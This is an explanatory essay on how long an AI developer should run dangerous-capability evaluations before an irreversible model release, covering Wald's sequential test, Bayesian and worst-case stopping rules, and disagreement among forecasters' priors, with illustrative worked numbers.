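# When to stop testing an AI model before an irreversible release if its danger is disputed

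## Release as a problem of when to stop testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. Developers of the most capable models run these evaluations before release, and every round takes time and money. At some point the developer has to stop and either release the model or withhold it. Statisticians have studied when to stop collecting evidence since the Second World War, and they have an exact rule for a decision maker who can put one number on the probability of danger. AI developers seldom have such a number, because one informed person may put the probability at 2 percent and another at 50. Research on what a careful tester should do in that case is newer and less settled, and it builds on the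 older rule.

The tests come in stages. In a February 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic listed automated tasks in virology and computational biology, trials that measured how much the model helped people with biological work, probing by experts, and further probing with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Human trials take longer than automated tests. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes one in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Anthropic's model, Claude, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric. Developers now rely more on these slower stages because models keep scoring near the top of the formal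 tests. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic no longer treats those tests as sufficient for its higher biological threshold, so it follows them with expert probing, human trials and tabletop exercises.

The developer can mistakenly release a model that has the hazardous capability or withhold one that lacks it. More testing makes both mistakes less likely, but it delays the release of a model that may well be safe, and it does not end in certainty. In September 2026 Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and released the model. A month earlier, partway through testing, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the capability it was testing for.

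### Wald's wartime problem

The theory of when to stop testing began with naval shells. The Statistical Research Group at Columbia University worked for the US war effort from 1942 to 1945, and its members included Milton Friedman, Harold Hotelling, Leonard Savage and Abraham Wald, according to Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020). The Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reprints Friedman's later description of the standard procedure. The statistician fixed a number of paired firings in advance, say 1,000. The Navy could regard design A as superior if it did better in more than 53 percent of them, and design B as superior if A did better in fewer than 47 percent. A result in between was inconclusive.

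Captain Garret L. Schuyler thought this wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer watching the firings would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly worse, and would want to stop. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, worked on the problem for a while without fully solving it, then took it to Wald.

Wald's answer was the sequential probability ratio test. Applied to an AI model, it compares the hypothesis that the model is dangerous with the hypothesis that it is safe. Each hypothesis implies how likely each possible test result is. After each result, the tester computes the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far if the model is dangerous, divided by their probability if it is safe. The tester sets an upper and a lower boundary for this ratio before starting. If the ratio reaches the upper boundary, the tester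 stops and concludes that the model is dangerous. If it reaches the lower one, the tester stops and concludes that the model is safe. Otherwise, the tester runs another test.

The error rates that the tester will accept determine the boundaries. Let α be the probability of concluding that a safe model is dangerous, and β the probability of concluding that a dangerous one is safe. For any run of results that ends at the lower boundary, the probability of that run from a dangerous model divided by its probability from a safe one equals the boundary. This ratio also holds for all such runs together, which have total probability β for a dangerous model and 1 − α for a safe one, so the lower boundary is β/(1 − α). The same reasoning gives (1 − β)/α for the upper boundary. Both formulas are exact only if the ratio lands on a boundary. It usually goes slightly past, which makes the true error rates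 smaller than the targets. In a QuantEcon simulation with targets of 5 and 10 percent, the actual rates were 1.2 and 2.2 percent.

Suppose a dangerous model solves 60 percent of the items in a set of hazardous tasks and a safe model solves 40 percent. Each solved item multiplies the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe by 1.5, and each failure divides it by 1.5. With both error rates set at 5 percent, the stopping boundaries are 19 and 1/19, and the ratio crosses one of them once successes and failures differ by eight. This takes 37 items on average, while a fixed-length test with the same accuracy needs about 76.

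That saving is typical. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test* puts it at 50 percent or more in many cases. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low or lower needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

But the proof covers only those two hypotheses. A model that solves 50 percent of the items in the example fits neither, and the tester would need 64 items on average to reach a decision. In other cases, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the average can exceed the length of the fixed test. In the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, the statistician Peter Armitage adds that the length of a single run varies a great deal around its average, and that the method works only if results come in without much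 delay. An automated screen easily meets that second condition. A human trial yields no results until its participants have finished and someone has graded their work, so a developer who relies on such trials gets results in a few large batches and has only a few points at which to decide whether to stop.

### From error rates to costs

Armitage also complained that Wald's test offers no clear way to choose α and β. A developer's choice between accepting a 5 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model has to depend on how bad each mistake would be, how much further testing costs, and how likely the model was to be dangerous before testing.

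Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, included those quantities in the problem. At each stage their decision maker either stops and takes a definite action or continues sampling. Each further observation incurs a loss, as does taking the wrong action. They characterised the best plan under very general assumptions, and solved for it explicitly when there are two actions, sampling is random and the loss from sampling is proportional to the number of observations. The developer also has two actions, release and withholding, and the loss from testing rises roughly in step with time, so the developer's problem is close to the case they solved.

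The decision maker in this version starts with a prior, the probability of danger before any results are in, and updates it by Bayes' rule. The best plan again has two thresholds, now expressed as probabilities. The decision maker keeps testing while the probability is between them and stops when it is near enough to 0 or 1, because another observation is then unlikely to change the action. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through an example with a loss of 25 for either mistake and 1.25 for each observation. The decision maker stops once the probability of the second hypothesis falls below 0.256 or rises above 0.794. If the loss per observation doubles, the decision maker stops sooner and is wrong more often.

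For someone who starts at even odds, those two probabilities correspond to likelihood ratios of 0.34 and 3.85. The cost-based plan is therefore equivalent to Wald's test, except that α and β are now results of the calculation. The probability thresholds depend only on the costs and on how informative the observations are, but the likelihood ratios needed to reach them also depend on the prior. Two developers with the same costs and tests will therefore release at the same probability of danger, but will demand different amounts of evidence if they start from different priors.

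### Evidence that arrives only if the model is dangerous

Capability testing is lopsided in a way that Wald's testing of shells was not. One clear demonstration of a hazardous capability proves that the model has it, while failing to find one is only weak evidence of safety, which grows as the search goes on. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies a version of Wald's problem with this structure. Its examples are a biotech executive trying to establish that a drug works and a theorist trying to prove a theorem, but the mathematics also applies when danger is what a test can prove.

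In the AI version, the model under test is either dangerous or safe, and p is the probability that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, testing exposes the danger at a rate λ per month, so the chance of exposure in a short time dt is λdt. Testing never raises a false alarm about a safe model, and it eventually exposes a dangerous one if it continues long enough. Real tests can miss a danger however long they run, a serious complication discussed later. Each month of testing brings a loss c, which includes the loss from delay. Releasing a dangerous model brings a loss H, withholding a safe one brings a loss B, and the two correct actions bring no loss.

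Testing that has so far found no sign of the danger is clean testing, and it lowers p. Bayes' rule gives the speed. Over a short stretch dt, a dangerous model stays silent with probability 1 − λdt and a safe one with probability 1, so after silence the probability of danger is

p(1 − λdt) / (1 − λp dt),

which is lower than p by λp(1 − p)dt. Clean testing therefore reduces p at the rate λp(1 − p). The fall is fastest when p is one half and slows to a crawl near 0 and near 1, where the tester is already almost sure.

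The same result is simpler in terms of odds. The odds of danger are p/(1 − p), and t months of clean testing multiply them by e^(−λt), because a dangerous model shows no sign of danger for that long with probability e^(−λt), and a safe model never shows one. The natural logarithm of the odds, logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)), therefore falls by λ with every clean month. A tester who puts the probability of danger at 50 percent has a logit of 0, and one who puts it at 10 percent has a logit of −2.2. If λ is 1, going from 50 percent to 10 percent takes 2.2 months of clean testing, and so does going from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

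### The release rule for a single prior

A single-prior tester is a decision maker who holds one prior and updates it as above. When should this tester stop testing and release the model?

Compare releasing now with testing for one more short stretch dt and then releasing if nothing has turned up. Releasing now carries an expected loss of pH. The extra stretch costs c·dt. In exchange there is a probability λp·dt that the danger exists and shows itself in that time, in which case the tester withholds the model and avoids the loss H. Going on is worth its price as long as λpH is greater than c, and the tester should release once p has fallen to

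p = c/(λH).

Considering only one more short step of testing is enough here because clean testing only lowers p. If one more step is not worth taking at today's p, no later step will be either. This approach would not normally settle a problem with a long horizon, since a step that is not worth taking by itself might lead to later steps that are. Auster and colleagues derive the same threshold in their online appendix by requiring the value of continuing to meet the value of stopping without a kink.

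The loss B from withholding a safe model does not appear in the formula. The tester is choosing between releasing now and releasing slightly later, and on this path withholds only after the danger has come to light, when withholding is certainly right. B matters at the other end. If p starts out high enough, the tester may do better to withhold the model at once and save the cost of testing. Finding that upper threshold takes the expected loss of the whole testing plan. For a tester with prior q, who will test for up to T months and then release, the general expression in Auster and colleagues reduces to

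(c/λ) × (1 + (1 − q)λT).

Withholding at once has an expected loss of (1 − q)B, and the upper threshold is the prior at which this equals the expected loss from testing. When the cost of testing, c, reaches λHB/(H + B), the two thresholds meet and no prior justifies testing. The tester then immediately chooses whichever of release and withholding has the lower expected loss.

### A running example

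Let λ be 1 per month, c be 0.05, B be 1 and H be 10. Releasing a dangerous model is then ten times as bad as never releasing a safe one, and a month of testing is a twentieth as bad. Testing exposes a dangerous model after one month on average, and has a 63 percent chance of doing so in any given month. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

The release threshold is 0.05/(1 × 10), or 0.5 percent. A tester who starts from a prior q reaches it after

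T = (logit q − logit 0.005)/λ

months of clean testing, where logit 0.005 is −5.29. The upper threshold works out at about 92 percent, and a tester who starts above it withholds without testing. Testing would stop making sense altogether at a cost of about 0.91 a month, so at 0.05 it is cheap.

| Prior | Expected loss: release now | Expected loss: withhold now | Expected loss: test first | Best plan |
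|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.12 | Test for up to 1.4 months |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.19 | Test for up to 3.1 months |
| 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | Test for up to 5.3 months |
| 90% | 9.00 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Test for up to 7.5 months |
| 95% | 9.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 | Withhold without testing |

In the last two rows, the tester with a 90 percent prior is willing to test the longest, while the tester with a 95 percent prior will not test at all. At 90 percent the plan allows for 7.5 months, but testing rarely takes that long, because the model is probably dangerous and tests usually reveal a dangerous model within a month or two. The tester gives up roughly 0.05, the loss from one month of testing, for a one-in-ten chance of saving a safe model worth 1. At 95 percent the same loss would bring only a one-in-twenty chance, and the expected gain no longer makes up for it.

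Each prior also implies an error rate. A tester with a prior of 10 percent stops after 3.1 clean months, and a dangerous model has a 4.5 percent chance of lasting that long undetected. A tester with a prior of 50 percent continues for 5.3 months, which lowers that chance to 0.5 percent. This chance is Wald's β, and it is nine times smaller for the second tester, although both testers have the same costs and both release when the probability of danger falls to 0.5 percent. The costs and the prior determine β, which answers Armitage's complaint for a tester who has a prior.

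The planned release date depends heavily on that prior. Someone who starts at 2 percent would release after 1.4 months, while someone who starts at 50 percent would wait 5.3. Both already assume that testing will show no sign of danger, so better results cannot close this 3.9-month gap. The gap is the difference between their logits divided by λ, so only a faster way of exposing danger would shorten it.

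### Why irreversibility makes waiting valuable

Auster and colleagues assume that both actions are final, and much of the value of testing comes from this assumption. In the running example, a developer with a prior of 5 percent who had to decide today would release, since the expected loss is 0.5 from release and 0.95 from withholding. A developer who can wait should first test for up to 2.3 months, which lowers the expected loss to 0.16. The option to wait is therefore worth 0.34 at that prior. It is worth most, about 0.72, at a prior of one in eleven, where release and withholding have the same expected loss.

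Waiting has this value because evidence can change what the developer does only if it arrives before an irreversible release. Once outsiders have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, the developer cannot get the copies back, even if it learns the next week that the model is dangerous. If the developer could instead recall the model as soon as the danger came to light, before anyone was harmed, it would have no reason to delay release to gather information. It could release on the first day, run the same tests while the model was in use, and reach the same decision. Limited and staged releases fall between these two cases.

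Showing that release is better than withholding is therefore not enough to justify release, because further testing may be better than either. In the running example, release beats withholding at any prior below 9.1 percent, but the best course at any prior between 0.5 and 9.1 percent is to keep testing. A developer who argues that the model is probably fine and that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm may be right and still release too soon. Likewise, withholding beats release at priors between 9.1 and 92 percent, but a developer who shelves the model immediately gives up a fair chance of finding out that it is safe.

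Finality is a less natural assumption for withholding than for release, because a developer can release a shelved model later. In this setup, B must represent the whole loss from never releasing a safe model. If shelving is only a pause, the actual loss is smaller than B, and withholding a model is harder to distinguish from testing it slowly.

Irreversibility also does not justify testing until no doubt remains. A tester who has reached the 0.5 percent threshold still faces an expected loss of 0.05 from release. Another month of testing would reduce that loss by about 0.03 on average, but would add a loss of 0.05. A single-prior tester would have reason to continue only if H were larger, a month of testing added less loss, or the test were faster.

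## Disputed priors and planning for the worst

A single-prior tester needs a starting probability of danger. A car insurer can estimate the chance of a crash from the records of millions of drivers, but an AI developer has very few accidents to go on and only a short line of earlier models, most of them weaker than the new one. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* counts a cyberattack on the US power grid as catastrophic only if it cuts off some 100 million people for about a week, which is roughly 10,000 times the disruption from the worst such attack so far. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an event by counting past cases. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 percent chance of AI doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

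The evidence that does exist has surprised forecasters in both directions. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* expected AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, examines forecasts of a trial in which novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27 percent of the novices with AI access to complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had just the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

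Argument has not closed the gap either. A 2022 tournament tested whether such disagreements could be resolved. AI experts put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent on average, while superforecasters, people with a track record of accurate forecasts, put it at 0.38 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The two groups worked together on the question, but neither moved far toward the other.

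### How far apart the forecasts are

More recent studies cover biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but they ask different questions and report different kinds of spread in the answers. Parry and colleagues surveyed individual forecasters about disease outbreaks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts anonymously in three rounds. The experts rated the risks in their own fields and could revise their answers after seeing others' reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives forecasts by four AI models from that September.

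| Study | Question | Central forecast | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists | Human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Median 0.3% | Middle half of forecasters: 0.005% to 1% |
| Saeri and colleagues: experts from a panel of 272 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 | Mean 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5%, for the mean only |
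| Forecasting Research Institute: expert panel | AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that kills over 10% of humanity | Median 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid | Not comparable: two scenarios |
| Forecasting Research Institute: four AI models | AI-caused catastrophe on that scale by 2050 | Median 6% | 1.5% to 7.5% |

The range that Saeri and colleagues give is a confidence interval, which shows how precisely they estimated the panel's average. A large enough panel could have a narrow interval even if its members disagreed widely. Their figures are high partly because their study counts a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, while the Forecasting Research Institute's question requires about 800 million deaths. For misaligned AI, the risk closest to loss of control, their panel's average estimate was about 17 percent by 2030.

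Some people in the field give higher probabilities for far worse outcomes. Harford reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a figure of 25 percent for the next few decades. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave no number but now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

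Log-odds make these spreads comparable. In the outbreak survey, the upper quartile of 1 percent has a logit of −4.6 and the lower quartile of 0.005 percent has a logit of −9.9. The width of disagreement, Δ, is the difference:

Δ = ln(0.01/0.99) − ln(0.00005/0.99995) = 5.3.

The odds at the upper quartile are therefore about 200 times those at the lower quartile, and half the forecasters were outside that range. The two camps in the 2023 collaboration were also 5.3 apart. The four AI models were only 1.7 apart, perhaps because they were trained on largely the same text.

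Even so, the averages of different groups can agree. In the forum discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts tend to be relatively aligned on AI-related biological and cyber risks. That fits the institute's biology study, in which 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters gave similar medians. The wide gaps are between individuals, and a developer consults individuals rather than whole groups.

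A forecast of an outbreak differs from a forecast that a particular model is dangerous, because someone can believe that a model would help a novice make a virus but that almost nobody would try. Among the 15 people who predicted the laboratory trial most accurately, the middle half of outbreak forecasts still ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 percent, a Δ of 4.3. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about what happens once a capability exists, which belongs in the loss H and not in the prior p. The survey shows that informed people's answers to a closely related question can differ by a factor of 200, but it does not measure how wide a developer's own disagreement is.

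The calculations use two invented sets of priors. The modest set runs from 5 to 20 percent and has a Δ of 1.56, close to the gap between the four AI models. The wide set runs from 1 to 50 percent and has a Δ of 4.6, a little less than the Δ for the middle half of the outbreak forecasts.

### Ellsberg's urns

A Bayesian would still tell the developer with the wide set to settle on a number. The best-known argument that a reasonable person may refuse to do so is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Epstein and Ji (2019) describe in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*.

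There are two urns of red and blue balls. One, the known urn, holds equal numbers of each colour. The player has no information about the mix in the other, the unknown urn. The player chooses an urn, bets on a colour, draws a ball and wins a prize if the ball is that colour. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

No single probability fits those choices. A player who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the unknown urn is below one half. If the player also prefers the known urn when betting on blue, they must think the chance of blue in the unknown urn is below one half too. The two chances would then add up to less than 1, which is impossible because they have to add up to exactly 1.

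Epstein and Ji note that many theorists take the example as a criticism of the view that rational people must have a single prior, though another response is that these players are making a mistake. A Bayesian who gives red a probability of one half in both urns treats them identically, despite knowing much more about one of them. A set of probabilities can represent this difference in knowledge. If a player thinks the unknown urn could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent red, a bet on either colour there has at worst a 30 percent chance of winning, compared with 50 percent for the known urn.

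### The maxmin rule

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a general theory of choice that economists call maxmin expected utility. The decision maker finds each plan's lowest expected payoff across all the priors in the set, then chooses the plan for which that payoff is highest. Auster and colleagues use this rule for their worst-case tester and note that Wald had suggested a robust approach of this kind in 1947.

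With losses instead of payoffs, the tester looks for the plan whose highest expected loss is lowest. Suppose a developer with the modest set must decide today, using the running example's losses of 10 for releasing a dangerous model and 1 for withholding a safe one. The highest expected loss from release is 0.20 × 10 = 2, under the 20 percent prior. The highest from withholding is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, under the 5 percent prior. The worst-case tester therefore prefers withholding.

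The least favourable prior therefore differs between the two actions, and Auster and colleagues design their model this way. If danger were the worse state whatever the developer did, the 20 percent prior would be the worst case for every plan. A worst-case tester would then behave exactly like a tester with a single prior of 20 percent.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from six conditions, or axioms, on a person's choices. Four are familiar from ordinary expected-utility theory:

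- The person can rank any two plans, and the rankings are consistent with one another.
- A small enough change in the odds does not reverse a strict preference.
- A plan that does at least as well in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all plans.

The other two set the theory apart. *Certainty independence* is a weaker form of a Bayesian condition. A Bayesian who prefers plan A to plan B must still prefer A if a coin toss might replace either one with a third plan C, whatever C is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if C has the same result in every state. They leave out the other cases because C might hedge A but not B. For example, if a player bets on red from the unknown urn and a fair coin decides whether to switch the bet to blue, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains.

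Under *uncertainty aversion*, which concerns the same kind of hedge, a person who is indifferent between two plans must find a coin toss between them at least as good as either. The developer can hedge by releasing with probability 1/11 and otherwise withholding. The expected loss is then 0.91 whether the model is dangerous or safe, which is less than the worst-case loss from either release or withholding. A tester with a single prior would never strictly prefer this lottery, because its expected loss under that prior always lies between those of the two actions.

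A person's choices satisfy all six conditions if and only if the person chooses as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of priors. The set of priors is therefore part of a description of one person's choices. The theorem does not imply that the set should match the range of opinion among a company's experts.

### Why clean testing leaves Δ unchanged

Auster and colleagues use prior-by-prior updating. When new results arrive, the tester applies Bayes' rule separately to every prior in the set and keeps all the posteriors. Other updating rules discard some of the priors. Because clean testing never changes the order of the priors, the tester only needs to track the lowest and the highest.

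After t clean months, every prior's logit has fallen by λt. The width of disagreement is then

(logit p_high − λt) − (logit p_low − λt) = logit p_high − logit p_low = Δ.

The two λt terms cancel, so Δ keeps its starting value. Any other evidence that everyone interprets alike also leaves Δ unchanged, because Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same likelihood ratio. With λ at 1 per month, the two example sets change as follows.

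| Clean months | Modest set (Δ = 1.56) | Wide set (Δ = 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% to 20% | 1% to 50% |
| 1 | 1.9% to 8.4% | 0.37% to 27% |
| 2 | 0.71% to 3.3% | 0.14% to 12% |
| 3 | 0.26% to 1.2% | 0.05% to 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.04% to 0.17% | 0.007% to 0.67% |

Over five months, the gap between the ends of the wide set shrinks from 49 percentage points to less than one. But the most worried colleague's odds of danger are still 99 times the least worried colleague's, just as they were on the first day. That ratio matters when a mistake would be very harmful, because the expected loss from release is proportional to the probability of danger even when the probability is tiny.

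Δ/λ is also the gap between the release dates of two testers who each use a single prior, one from each end of the set. The gap is 1.6 months for the modest set and 4.6 months for the wide set. With the wide set, one tester would release after 0.7 clean months and the other after 5.3.

The gap in percentage points can even grow for a while. Two colleagues who start at 90 and 99 percent are 9 points apart. After two clean months they are at 55 and 93 percent, 38 points apart, although Δ has not changed. The dispute ends if testing exposes the danger, because every prior in the set then jumps to 1.

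Real forecasters do not always behave like this. Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues showed 65 of the 77 forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and each other's forecasts. The range of outbreak forecasts narrowed notably, but 26 people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If they had all agreed on what the trial implied, Bayes' rule would have required every forecast to move in the same direction and by the same amount in log-odds. Some forecasters must have read the evidence differently or moved toward their peers' forecasts, and the study cannot separate these two explanations.

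So talking to colleagues may narrow a dispute that test results alone would leave unchanged. Disagreement about the tests themselves can also widen the dispute. If the most worried colleague thinks that testing exposes danger at half the rate the others assume, each clean month lowers that colleague's logit by 0.5 and the others' by 1, so Δ grows by 0.5 a month.

### A set of priors or an average?

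A company whose staff disagree could treat their opinions as a prior set or average them and follow the single-prior rule. Averaging is more common. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes medians of its human and AI forecasts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) combines estimates from human and AI-simulated experts by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws repeatedly from the individual estimates to produce an overall result.

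The best reason to average is that an average weights each view by how many people hold it, which a set of priors does not. The set from 1 to 50 percent is the same whether half the staff say 50 percent or one person in a hundred does. Asking more people can widen the set but never narrow it, so a company that consults broadly would plan around the beliefs of its most alarmed and most relaxed employees.

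However, the answer depends on how the company averages the priors. For the wide set, the ordinary mean of 1 and 50 percent is 25.5 percent, while averaging in log-odds gives 9.1 percent. In the running example, a single-prior tester would test for up to 4.2 months with the higher average and up to 3.0 months with the lower. For the modest set, the two methods give 12.5 and 10.3 percent, and the testing times differ by only about a week.

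With ordinary means, the result also depends on when the company averages. If it averages the wide set before testing and then sees three clean months, it arrives at a 1.7 percent probability of danger. If the two colleagues update separately and the company averages afterwards, it arrives at 2.4 percent. The results differ because clean months are evidence against the colleague who expected danger, so that colleague's opinion should count for less by the end, but a fixed half-and-half average still gives both opinions equal weight. Averaging in log-odds gives the same result in either order, because clean months lower every logit by the same amount.

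An average also hides how much people disagree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the total variation in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A release committee that sees only a median of 0.3 percent cannot tell whether everyone said 0.3 percent or the answers ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent.

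Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory suggests a way to choose between averaging the opinions and keeping them as a set. The prior set belongs to the decision maker, so it should include a colleague's number only if the people responsible for the release find that number defensible themselves. This test will eliminate some disagreements. Saeri and colleagues point out that experts may differ only because they have misunderstood a definition or not thought a question through, and that repeated rounds of explanation can remove such differences. A company should hold these rounds before it either averages or keeps a set. If the remaining opinions are as close as the modest set, it loses little by averaging them. If they still differ by a factor of 99 in the odds, the average depends mostly on the choice of formula, and the set more accurately represents what the company knows.

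## Why planning for the worst prolongs testing

A company that keeps its disagreement as a set of priors still has to choose a release date. With the modest set, which runs from 5 to 20 percent, a worst-case tester releases after 3.9 months of clean testing, while a tester with a single prior at its midpoint releases after 3.1 months. Auster and colleagues proved the general result behind this gap, but the figures in months come from applying their rule to the running example's invented losses.

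### The highest prior sets the release date

Suppose the tester has seen several clean months and is considering releasing the model. Release causes no loss if the model is safe and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous, so the expected loss is greatest under the highest prior. The same is true of testing a little longer and then releasing, because a few more weeks of testing add little loss compared with the 10 lost if the danger goes undetected. A worst-case tester therefore compares both options under the highest prior and makes the same choice as a single-prior tester who holds it. Both keep testing until that prior has fallen to c/(λH), which is 0.5 percent in the running example.

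By then the midpoint prior, which is the log-odds average of the two ends and equals 10.3 percent for the modest set, is well below the threshold. Single-prior testers at the two ends release Δ/λ months apart, and the midpoint tester releases halfway between them. The worst-case tester therefore overruns the midpoint tester by

T_high − T_mid = (logit p_high − logit p_mid)/λ = Δ/(2λ).

For the modest set this overrun is 1.56/2, or 0.78 months, a little over three weeks. For the wide set it is 2.3 months.

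The formula does not contain H, B or c. A larger H makes both testers more cautious, but it delays both releases by the same amount.

The biotech executive in Auster et al. looks stubborn to an outsider, because the executive keeps trying to show that a drug works long after a colleague with a single prior would have given up. Each failed attempt makes it less likely that the drug works, but the executive still worries that the failures were bad luck.

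The exact formula holds only when evidence can prove danger but not safety. Auster and colleagues also solved a version in which noisy evidence arrives gradually and can point either way. In that version, the worst-case tester still tests too long near the point of stopping, but stops somewhat before every prior in the set favours stopping. Continuing is less attractive because later evidence might move the tester toward the opposite decision, where testing would again run too long.

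### When the greater fear is a futile search

So far the tester has worried only about releasing a dangerous model. But a long testing plan can also go wrong if the model is safe, because the tester then spends months searching for a danger that does not exist.

Take any plan of the form "test for up to T months, then release". If the model is safe, the loss is cT. If it is dangerous, the expected loss is

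(c/λ)(1 − e^(−λT)) + He^(−λT),

where the first term is the cost of testing and the second is the loss if testing misses the danger. In the running example the two losses are equal at T = 4.1 months, when both are 0.21. With a shorter plan the tester loses more if the model is dangerous, so the highest prior is the worst case. With a longer plan the tester loses more if it is safe, and the worst case is the lowest prior. The modest set's plan of 3.9 months is on the short side of this line, so the highest prior is the worst case from the first day to the last.

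The same 4.1 months turns up in the single-prior tester's expected loss from testing, (c/λ)(1 + (1 − q)λT), where T is the planned testing time for prior q. This loss is small when q is near 0, because the tester soon releases, and when q is near 1, because testing soon exposes the danger. In between it has a peak, and setting its slope to zero puts the peak where

1/q = λT.

In the running example, the solution is q = 24 percent, with T = 4.1 months and an expected loss of 0.21. Economists usually plot payoffs instead of losses, so the peak is the minimum of the value function in their graphs. The online appendix of Auster and colleagues gives the slope for a case in which both mistakes are equally bad. That slope leads to the same condition because B does not affect the loss from testing.

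The peak matters because it identifies the best plan for a tester who can commit to a release date on the first day. No plan can have a worst-case loss below 0.21 over the wide set of priors, from 1 to 50 percent, because the set includes 24 percent, and at that prior even the best plan loses 0.21. Testing for up to 4.1 months loses 0.21 whether the model is dangerous or safe, so it loses 0.21 under every prior in the set and is the best committed plan.

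If the whole set lies below the peak, as the modest set does, the best committed plan is the one a single-prior tester would choose with the highest prior. If the whole set lies above the peak, the best committed plan is the one for the lowest prior. With priors from 30 to 60 percent, for example, the tester would plan as if the prior were 30 percent and commit to releasing after 4.4 clean months. This is because the tester already expects to test for a long time, and that time is most likely to be wasted under the lowest prior.

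### How the tester abandons its own plan

Suppose nothing holds the tester to the plan. With the wide set, the tester initially plans to release at 4.1 months. If testing is still clean by then, the probability of danger under the highest prior has fallen from 50 to 1.6 percent. Under that prior, releasing immediately has an expected loss of 0.16, while testing for up to another 1.1 months and then releasing has an expected loss of 0.11. The tester therefore keeps testing and doesn't release until 5.3 months.

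The planned release date starts to slip much earlier. Half a month in, the highest prior is still above 24 percent and the lowest is still below it. The best plan is then to test for up to another 4.1 months, which moves the planned release to 4.6 months. For the first five weeks, each clean day delays the planned release by a day. After that, every prior in the set is below 24 percent, the highest prior is the worst case, and the date stays at 5.3 months.

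A tester who behaves like this is naive, choosing the plan that looks best at each moment without foreseeing that they will later choose a different one. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) defines the naive stopping time as the first moment when stopping immediately looks best. A sophisticated tester reasons backward from the end and may stop early because they foresee the delay. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) measures how severe the inconsistency is by the gap between the naive and sophisticated plans.

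| Plan for the wide set | Loss if dangerous | Loss if safe | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint prior: release after 3.0 months | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Best committed plan: 4.1 months | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Naive tester: 5.3 months | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

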